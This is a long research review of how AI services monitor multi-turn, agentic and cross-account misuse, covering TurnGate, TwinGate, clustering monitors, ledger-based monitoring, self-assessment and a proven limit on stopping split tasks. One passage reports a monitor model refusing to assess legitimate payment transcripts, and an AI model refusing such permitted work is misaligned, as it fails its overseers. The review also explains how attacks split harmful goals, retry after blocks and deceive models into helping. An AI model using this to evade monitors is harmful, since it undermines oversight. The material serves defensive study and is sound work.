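| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's policy | 0.928 | 89.5% | 45.9% | 0.802 |
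| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 69.3% | 26.8% | 0.634 |

The split-task figures for the guard models leave out the harder conversations, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

### What the extra context buys

Reading the whole conversation raised the catch rate from 78.4% to about 95%. The AUC also rose by 0.033 to 0.089 on all nine models that ran both kinds of monitor. With Mistral Small 3.2, the catch rate rose from 35.0% to 95.3%. This is good evidence that context helps when a task's pieces arrive in one conversation.

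The single-reply monitor's AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for attacks whose pieces are supposed to look harmless. The agent's replies may reveal more than the requests do, since the agent eventually has to do something harmful. The model that wrote the replies also knew the overall goal and sometimes acted on it ahead of time. Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 conversations without showing the model the goal, and a cumulative monitor's AUC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. They did not report the same check for the single-reply monitor.

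A 10% false-positive rate is also a very loose limit. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, only about one flag in a thousand would be right. On Gemma, three main monitors were each tested against two kinds of attack, and only one of the six combinations could meet a 2% false-positive limit. Gemma gave many harmless conversations the highest possible score, so no threshold can separate them from harmful ones.

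The prompt injection results show that it matters whether a monitor scores the text or the agent's action. Every transcript in that part contains a planted instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that scores the text finds the same malicious content in harmful and harmless transcripts, so it does little better than chance. Scoring the agent's action instead raised the AUC from 0.521 to 0.985, and on split tasks it lowered the AUC by only 0.008.

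### Too early, or just in time?

The best configuration placed its first flag inside the harm window in only half of the harmful conversations. That figure is generous, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same conversations they tested on. When they instead set thresholds beforehand on a separate set of harmless conversations, most of the timing figures got worse.

| Monitor | In the window | Early | Late | Never flagged |
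|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes from the conversation | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Latest reply alone | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
| Whole conversation, latest action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Late flags were rare. The third monitor's threshold was too lenient, flagging 13% of harmless conversations, but the monitor still averaged only 26.0% in the window over 500 random choices of the separate set, compared with 32.7% for the monitor that read only the latest reply. More context made monitors better at catching split tasks but, by this measure, worse at timing their flags.

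Many of the early flags look reasonable, however. The researchers examined 21 of them, and 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking up a target's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was a clear mistake. The monitor that judged overall intent also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

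The start of the window is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labelled it, and when a second model labelled 40 of the conversations, the two chose the same message in 27. I read the timing results more as a warning about automatic blocking than as a measure of error. A service that responds to a flag with a closer check may well want the deceptive draft flagged, but one that ends the conversation will sometimes do so over preparation that could still have had an innocent purpose.

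### Unrelated requests in between

In the harder set, each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of containing an unrelated request from a harmless task. On Gemma, every monitor's catch rate fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, and no AUC changed by more than 0.012.

Timing also changed little. The monitor that worked from quotes put its first flag in the window in 48% of the harder conversations. The next highest were the two that judged the latest action with the whole conversation in view, at 41% and 35%. The single-reply monitor was at 32%. The monitors that judged overall intent or only the user and tool messages changed by 3 points or less, except for the plain prompt with reasoning, which dropped 3 to 5 points. With Qwen3.6 27B as the monitor, the best three configurations reached 47% to 52%.

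This is reassuring, but the test is milder than it sounds. The harder conversations average 42 messages, while the harmless ones they are compared with average 28 and have no interruptions. The extra length gives a monitor more chances to flag something, which may offset some of the difficulty. A misuser could also add far more unrelated material than the test's one request in every other gap.

### When the agent refuses

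The 1,644 conversations that end in a refusal are a test of whether a monitor follows what the agent does. Each copies a harmful conversation up to some point, then has the agent decline to continue. An agent that declines at the first harmful step has done nothing harmful.

On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, well above the 10% limit for ordinary harmless ones. The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% on nine of the ten models that ran it. It typically scored the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10 for maliciousness, apparently because a refusal to help with fraud mentions fraud.

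Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because they define harm as something the agent does. Someone looking for users who misuse the agent would count many of the flags as correct, since the user did ask for help with a crime. But if the score is meant for deciding whether to stop the agent, rating a refusal as highly malicious is a mistake under either view.

### TurnGate: blocking the reply that completes the harm

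The right moment to intervene is different in a chat, where the harm comes from what the user learns. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define it as the closure turn:

closure turn = the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply about to be sent, contains enough information to achieve the harmful goal

The monitor TurnGate reads the conversation so far and the model's finished reply, then decides whether to show the reply to the user. It resembles an exchange classifier that also reads earlier turns. Two users can ask identical questions and reach closure at different turns, or never, depending on how much the model reveals.

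To train it, the researchers had an automated attacker question a commercial model about 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker adapted its questions to the answers and stopped when a language model judged that it had enough information. This produced 8,000 harmful conversations, each with a labelled closure turn. The researchers also used 8,000 harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary.

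The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the labels for each turn. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding TurnGate for passing replies before closure and for blocking at closure. They penalized it for missing the closure turn, for blocking a harmless conversation, and for blocking too soon.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed |
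|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation and reply | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| 4B model trained on labels for whole conversations | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

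TurnGate and the GPT-5.2 monitor given the same information passed about the same share of harmless conversations, but TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful ones and GPT-5.2 stopped 21%. Both read the whole conversation, so the difference comes from training. The trained model in the row above TurnGate missed fewer attacks but blocked almost 40% of harmless conversations, because its training labels didn't mark when a conversation became harmful.

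The advantage shrank on subjects the monitor wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. On chemistry, the version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry, and it passed 73.9% of harmless conversations, compared with 97.4%.

The monitor also failed more often when the attacker kept trying. Shen and colleagues let the attacker respond to blocks by backing up and trying another route. The attacker succeeded on 26% of the goals after one round of attempts and on nearly 68% after five. The other defences did worse, but a monitor offers much less protection than its single-conversation results suggest when an attacker can retry.

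TurnGate had a false-positive rate of 16.6% on harmless conversations that were designed to resemble attacks. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but it should be lower in everyday use because most ordinary conversations are nothing like an attack. The test did not measure how much lower.

### Paranoid Monitors: when more history raises suspicion everywhere

Long histories can also make a monitor treat everything as suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested this on an AI agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts. The monitor checks for wrongdoing by the agent rather than the user, but its task is similar. In one of four kinds of violation, the agent splits a forbidden payment into three smaller ones and sends harmless messages in between.

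The monitors gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was

suspicion gap = average score of harmful transcripts − average score of harmless ones

Each harmful transcript had a harmless version without the violation, so a gap near zero between their suspicion ratings means the monitor could not tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated them reasonably well in shorter transcripts for some kinds of violation, but the gap nearly vanished beyond 50,000 tokens. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate the harmless versions as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

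Guard models reading harmful samples inside Wikipedia text had failed differently. They missed more samples as the text grew, but their false alarms hardly changed. Yang and colleagues think their monitors failed to track the details and defaulted to treating content as suspicious. A history full of payments and private emails contains more that looks suspicious than an encyclopedia does.

Their remedy splits the work between two model calls. The first reads everything and writes a ledger, a neutral list of the relevant facts, such as who received which payment, and the second gives the score from the ledger alone. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens.

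The ledger also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 80% to 100% of the split-payment transcripts, depending on their length, apparently because it took the task as a request to help with money laundering. It did not refuse to list the payments. But the ledger's neutral wording sometimes obscured the pattern, so the second call gave the split payments a low score. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little from the ledger on the more complex violations.

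The comparison gives the ledger an advantage, because Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each of the four violations. Those instructions specified what sort of fact the first call should look for, while the ordinary monitor was asked only to look for suspicious behaviour in general. A service rarely knows in advance what a misuser is trying to do.

The quote-based monitor in the misuse benchmark is a fairer test of the same idea. Its first call picks out passages relevant to suspicion, and its second call scores those quotes alongside the user's first message. On Gemma, it had the best timing of all the monitors. On Qwen3.6 27B, it did worse than a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the latest action, with an AUC of 0.919 against 0.962. Separating the search for evidence from the verdict seems promising, but the benefit depends on the model and on how well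 the first call selects passages.

### When the model assesses its own conversation

Companies usually use a separate system for monitoring. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes specialised versions of Claude that each look for particular kinds of violation while the conversation continues. In October 2026, Anthropic reported results for self-assessment, in which the model reviews its own conversation after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

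These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can make mistakes. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of real misuse and all its flags are correct. Self-assessment would then catch between 62% and 82% of real misuse, depending on how much it catches of the misuse the classifier misses. The agreement rate alone cannot narrow that range. It also counts the model's correct flags as errors when the classifier missed the misuse.

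One objection is that a misled model is a poor judge of whether it has been misled. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the attackers persuaded Claude that they were testing defences. If Claude believed this when it helped them, it might well still believe it when assessing the conversation afterwards. A separate monitor can also fall for a false story, but it has not spent the conversation acting on that story.

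The objection seems only partly right. After replying, the model answers a different question. It no longer has to decide how to be helpful, and it can see everything it revealed. In Fu and colleagues' study, models sometimes worked out a scattered harmful request correctly and fulfilled it anyway, so a model can have the relevant information without acting on it. Asking the model directly for a verdict might lead it to use that information.

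We can't settle this from the overall figure of 78%, because it may include many conversations in which the model refused, which are easy to recognise. The useful number would be the catch rate on conversations where the model gave harmful help, ideally as judged by people. The high rate on high-priority cases is encouraging, but these may also be the most blatant.

### A hundred chances to be wrong

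A cumulative monitor judges the same conversation again and again, so its false alarms add up as they do over separate items. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per judgement and independent errors, the chance of at least one in 100 judgements is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 1%, the operator would have to reduce the rate per judgement to about 0.01%.

However, errors in one conversation are rarely independent. The monitor reads almost the same text for its fiftieth and fifty-first judgements, so if it passes the conversation at one, it will probably pass it at the next. In the table, the average false-positive rate per judgement is 0.1% in every row. In the middle row, 1% of harmless conversations concern subjects that confuse the monitor, and each judgement in those conversations has a 10% chance of being a false alarm.

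| How the errors are related | Harmless conversations flagged within 100 judgements |
|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% |
| Concentrated in 1% of conversations | 1.0% |
| Identical throughout each conversation | 0.1% |

Correlation lowers the number of interrupted conversations but concentrates the interruptions on the same people. In the middle row, the monitor flags nearly everyone who discusses a confusing subject at length.

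It also makes repeated judgements less valuable. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching an attack at each of ten independent judgements would catch 89% of attacks. If all ten judgements always agreed, it would catch only 20%.

Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested a check on users' behaviour that flags a conversation if any turn looks suspicious. It caught 40 of 50 adversarial conversations but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, each 7 to 12 turns long. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 7% per turn would be enough to flag about half of harmless ten-turn conversations.

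An operator can set a sensible threshold without knowing the correlation. It can run the monitor over complete harmless conversations, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds this way. The method accounts for repetition and correlation, provided the test conversations are as long as the real ones. If suspicion scores rise with length, as Yang and colleagues found, a threshold chosen on short conversations will flag too many harmless long ones.

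### Cost and delay

Rereading a conversation after every message is expensive. If a conversation has N messages of L tokens each, reading every message once takes N·L tokens, but rereading everything each time takes

L · N(N + 1)/2

In a conversation of 30 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 93,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 if it reads each message once. A server can avoid much of the extra work by storing its computations for text it has already processed, and a monitor that judges only the agent's messages needs fewer passes.

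Another way to save money is to use a smaller model. In the misuse benchmark, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that read the whole conversation caught 88% of the split tasks, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family caught 84% when it read only the latest reply. For this kind of attack, spending money on context seems to catch more than spending it on a larger monitor.

Asking the monitor to reason step by step wasn't worth the extra output. On Gemma, it made the output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUC.

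Cascades are harder to use against split tasks than against blunt requests. If the low-compute first stage reads only the latest message, it will clear most pieces of a split task as harmless, and the cumulative monitor behind it will never receive them. The first stage needs to keep some record of earlier messages, such as a running score.

The delay a monitor adds depends on when it runs. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate adds negligible time per turn, but it needs the finished reply, so a service that normally displays text as the model writes it would have to hold back the whole reply until then. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), which deals with hateful picture stories made one image at a time, recommends judging the user's accumulated requests before generating the next image. This avoids producing the harmful image, but the monitor cannot take account of what the model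 is about to output.

An agent may take hundreds of steps, so even a one-second check before each would add minutes. A service could run the monitor alongside the agent and make the agent wait only before steps it cannot undo, such as sending an email or a payment. Early flags would then give a slower monitor or a person time to look before the agent reached such a step. Self-assessment does not delay the reply, but it cannot stop it either, and can affect only what happens next in the conversation or to the account.

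## Can a service connect requests made in separate sessions or accounts?

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still miss a task split across several conversations. To catch it, a stateful defence has to link one misuser's requests without also linking those of unrelated people.

In an August 2026 study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping requests. A visible group contains the requests the service can connect through an account, timing, network routing or other metadata. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same party. Harm depends on the coalitions, but the service can observe only the visible groups. Requests from a family that shares one account form a single visible group but may belong to several coalitions, while requests from a misuser with six accounts form one coalition but may be split across six visible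 groups.

### Accounts, clusters and retrieval

The simplest approach is to keep a record for each account, as Brown and colleagues did with their buffer of suspicious requests, but this doesn't connect requests from different accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares conversations from all accounts instead. An ordinary monitor first gives each conversation with an AI agent a suspicion score. The system then computes an embedding of the text and adds the conversation to the cluster with the most similar centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster. When their top scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. Several moderate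 scores can therefore trigger a review even if none would alone. The system added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

The researchers tested this on hacking exercises that an automated attacker had divided among several agents, none of which received the full task. They hid the agents' conversations among harmless coding and web-browsing sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

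| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt about 14,700 of them.

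Clustering works only if the pieces of a task resemble each other, but two pieces of one harmful project may have little in common on the surface. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *TwinGate* by training the embedding itself. They also assume the worst case for linking, in which the service has no reliable account data.

They trained a small model on the pieces of several thousand harmful aims. Training pulls pieces of the same aim together and pushes harmless requests away from them. It doesn't pull harmless requests towards each other, because that would crowd unrelated subjects together. In use, TwinGate stores a vector z of length 1 for every request it receives. It blocks the request at time t if

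highest value of zₜ · zⱼ over all earlier requests j > threshold

Before TwinGate applies this rule, a second model without this training checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, so a harmless question isn't blocked just because many people ask it.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful aims that were not in its training data, and it flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, it first blocked a piece at position 2.65 on average. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one lowered the catch rate from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without TwinGate, 9% with it, and at most 18% when the attacker tried to get around TwinGate.

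TwinGate needs only one match to block a request, so it can block someone because of what a stranger asked earlier. At a false-block rate of 0.2% per request, someone who sends 100 requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent.

Storage is another constraint. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at that test's rate of 1,000 requests a second. Merging similar old records kept the defence effective with a quarter of the storage, but performance fell noticeably with only 15%. The TwinGate paper acknowledges that keeping user data indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles.

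### When harmless people ask for the same thing

The harmless traffic in these two studies was mostly about other subjects, so a monitor could do well just by recognising the topic. Separating a misuser from harmless people who want exactly the same help is much harder. The August study, led by *TwinGate*'s first author, Bowen Sun, focuses on this problem.

Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity and used nine to develop their method. Of the other 491 tasks, 262 met their conditions for a decomposition attack, one of which was that the service's answers to the separate pieces worked when combined. The main test used the 91 tasks for which they had at least ten harmless versions of every piece.

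Those 91 tasks require 365 operations, where an operation is one unit of functionality that a program can test. Language models wrote harmless requests for the same operations, set in ordinary workplaces and projects. The researchers kept a request only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request, which left 11,393 harmless requests. They used a separate collection of ordinary chats to measure how often a defence blocked unrelated traffic.

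For each operation, the researchers repeatedly changed which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so a defence could not succeed by recognising some quirk in how the attacker's requests were written.

### The limit with one attempt

The study proves how well any defence could do under these conditions, even with unlimited computation and perfect knowledge of what each request provides.

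Suppose that c harmless users ask for the same operation as the misuser, and that the service can't observe any difference between the misuser's request and theirs. If the defence blocks the misuser's request with probability p, it must on average block each harmless request with probability p too. The expected number of harmless requests blocked is therefore c·p.

To stop a task, the defence needs to block only one of its operations, so it should choose the one that the fewest harmless users want. Let

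- d = the number of harmless requests for that cheapest operation,
- D = the sum of d over all the tasks the service wants to protect,
- B = the expected number of harmless requests blocked during one attack.

Stopping one task with probability r costs at least d·r. If the attacker's success rate is to be no higher than s on any task, the defence must stop each task with probability of at least 1 − s. Adding up the costs gives B ≥ D(1 − s), which rearranges to

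lowest possible success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

A defence can reach this limit by making a single random draw for the whole attack. With probability B/D, it blocks every request for the cheapest operation of each task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

The balanced case has one harmless request for each of the 365 operations. Each task then has d = 1, so D is 91. To stop every task, the service must block 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.9%. If the service will block only 1% of harmless requests, B is 3.65, and the attacker succeeds at least 1 − 3.65/91 = 96% of the time.

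The result is similar for the 11,393 requests in the study. Each operation had between 10 and 53 harmless requests, and D was 1,998. Stopping every task would block 17.5% of the harmless requests. If the service could block at most 1% of them, the attacker's success rate would still be at least 94%.

### What retries change

People whose requests are blocked can try again, whether they are misusers or not. Let R be the number of attempts allowed for each operation, β the share of harmless requests blocked, and δ the value of D divided by the number of harmless requests before any retries. The limit becomes

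lowest possible success = max(0, 1 − β / (δ · [R − (R − 1)β]))

In the balanced case, δ is 0.249. With β at 1%, the limit is 96.0% for one attempt and 1 − 0.01/(0.249 × 4.96), or 99.2%, for five.

The limit rises because the defence has to refuse the misuser five times, so it also refuses matching harmless users five times, and each refusal uses up part of the 1%. The service could instead count each harmless user once, and only if all their attempts fail. The limit is then 1 − f/δ, where f is the share of harmless users whose attempts all fail. This limit does not depend on the number of attempts, and it stays at 96% when f is 1%. The rise from 96% to 99% is therefore partly a result of how the service counts false blocks.

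Attackers also learn from retries. In a simulation, an attacker with a fixed approach had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked its requests reached 99.4%. The service doesn't benefit in the same way, because it can't tell from a block whether the person it turned away was a misuser.

### How the ten policies performed

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, each allowed to block at most 1% of matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. One policy was no defence, and eight were monitors that a service could run, including adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor. The tenth was told exactly which operation each request provided, information that no real service has.

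The researchers set the thresholds on some families of tasks and tested the policies on 11 held-out families. The table shows selected results with one attempt.

| Policy | Attack success | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model reading one request | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known operations | 83.5% | 4.6% |
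| Language model given earlier requests and task descriptions | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Cumulative monitor | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact operations, one record for all users | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that stayed within both caps left attack success at 99% or higher. In a second test with many harmless requests per operation, attack success under every such policy reached 100% after two attempts. Poor thresholds were only a small part of the problem. When the researchers chose thresholds using the new families, the lowest attack success was 96.3% at the 1% cap and 60.3% at a 10% cap.

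The privileged policy separates the problem of recognising a request from that of linking requests together. With one record for all users, it stopped every attack, but it also linked requests from unrelated users and blocked a quarter of the matching harmless requests. It blocked no harmless requests when it kept a separate record for each visible group, but it also stopped no attacks. A hypothetical defence that also had data on who received each answer would stop every attack and block no harmless requests.

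The results for the ordinary monitors are weaker evidence than they look. Four of them relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. The harmless requests all opened with similar background text, which filled those 400 characters in 2,488 of 2,491 cases in the main test set, so the model almost never reached the actual request. The adapted TwinGate read 64 tokens of requests that were usually more than 1,000 tokens long. A repaired version still blocked nothing within the caps, but the researchers did not rebuild all the monitors at full strength. The proof avoids this weakness because it assumes the defence understands every request perfectly.

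### What the limit assumes

The most important assumption is that harmful and harmless requests can't be told apart by their text or by how they are grouped. The experiment makes this true by changing which request belongs to the attacker, so it cannot show whether the assumption holds for real attacks. The clustering results suggest that it fails for some. Brown and colleagues found that pieces of an attack can share traces of its goal, and that repeat attackers leave similar requests under different accounts.

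The limit also assumes that the attacker can get identities the service cannot connect and has no other way to obtain the operations, and that each operation belongs to only one task. If tasks share operations, one block can protect several of them. When Sun and colleagues merged 80% of the operations across tasks, the share of matching harmless requests that had to be blocked to stop everything fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

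The result also depends on the choice of cap. The 1% cap applies only to harmless requests that match an attacker's, and these may be a tiny share of all traffic. In one of the study's simulations, they were 0.061% of harmless requests. Blocking a quarter of them would stop every attack and block about 0.016% of all harmless traffic, less than the 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system flagged. In another simulation, they made up 5% of harmless traffic, and the share of all harmless traffic blocked was 1.3%.

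Sun and colleagues prefer the stricter measure because adding unrelated traffic makes a defence look less disruptive without changing whom it blocks, which is a good reason to report it. But a service may reasonably accept many false blocks in a narrow and very dangerous field, as Anthropic does when it sends virology questions to a weaker model. The service would still need to know which tasks to protect and to recognise their operations reliably.

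### Where a defence can still work

Grouping requests can help if harmless users are recognisable. Suppose all the harmless requests for an operation come from one stable group, such as a company that regularly needs the same kind of code, while the misuser's request comes from an unfamiliar account. The service can pick one operation per task and block the first request for it from any new group. This blocks one harmless request per task, or 91 of 11,393, and stops every attack limited to one attempt.

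The next table applies the retry formula to three cases, each with 1% of matching harmless requests blocked. The first two rows show the best result any defence could achieve. The third shows the result of the rule for new groups.

| Case | Harmless requests blocked to stop every task | Attack success, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless request per operation, no useful grouping | 24.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
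| The study's 11,393 requests, no useful grouping | 17.5% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| The same requests from stable, recognisable groups | 0.8% | 0% | 37.1% | 74.8% |

Real traffic probably lies between the last two rows. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random groupings between these extremes, and median attack success was 80% with one attempt and 99% with sixteen. No public data show how harmless users are grouped or who shares answers with whom.

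A defence is also more likely to work when few harmless users want an operation. If none do, the service can block it. On the new task families, which had only one harmless request for each of the attacker's, two monitors cut the attacker's one-attempt success rate to 40% and 65%, apparently within both caps. After five attempts, the success rates were 84% and 100%. The headline result of at least 99% therefore depends on harmless users requesting the same operations fairly often.

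### Verified identity

One remedy is to find out who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses, such as access to certain capabilities. A user may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie, and a company called Persona runs the check. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations.

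The page does not mention connecting accounts. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, and it is unclear whether this would allow it to look for one person behind several accounts. An identity check also cannot reveal whether several verified people are sharing answers. The check would mainly help by making new identities harder to get.

ID checks also burden some people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so someone without a standard ID may be unable to pass. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the data can include a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a small group whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Users have criticised Persona's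 rules on keeping data, and Constantin's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) also reports concerns about the biometric data.

Identity checks can affect access in ways that users cannot easily challenge. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after verification. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

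A narrower option is to verify only users who need sensitive help. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences organisations. In the one-attempt limit, they lower D by moving harmless demand out of the anonymous traffic. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the harmless requests for every operation came from verified organisations, and that misusers could not get verified. Stopping every task would then block 3.5% of the harmless requests in the study instead of 17.5%. At a 1% cap, the lowest possible attack success would fall from 94% to about 71%. The harmless requests still blocked would come from independent researchers, students and others with no organisation to vouch for them.

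### Charges and control over answers

A service can also make repeated attempts more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, customers using Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 pay for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model has written anything. The company says it does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to blocks for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, are free if they come before any output.

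Such a charge should discourage people from testing a classifier with thousands of requests, but it would probably do little against a small decomposition attack. In Sun and colleagues' test with many matching harmless requests, attackers needed an average of 3.5 to 5.4 requests per task, even when they could try each operation five times. A fee high enough to deter them would also be a serious cost for harmless users, who would be paying for the classifier's mistakes. Limiting the number of attempts would also hurt harmless users, because it stops them from rewording questions that the service wrongly refused.

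The last group of remedies controls what someone can do with the answers. When an agent works inside a company's systems, the operator can restrict its tools, run its code in an isolated environment or require separate permission for risky actions. The operator can also check the results before they take effect. These checks can reveal evidence that was never in the requests, such as two harmless-looking programs being combined to copy a customer database. The operator may be able to stop the copying without knowing how many accounts were used to write the programs.

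This works best where the service or its customer controls the place where the harm would occur. It can't help much when someone copies text from a chat and uses it elsewhere. Extending control that far would mean tracking what people do after they leave the service, which would intrude on their privacy much more than storing their requests.
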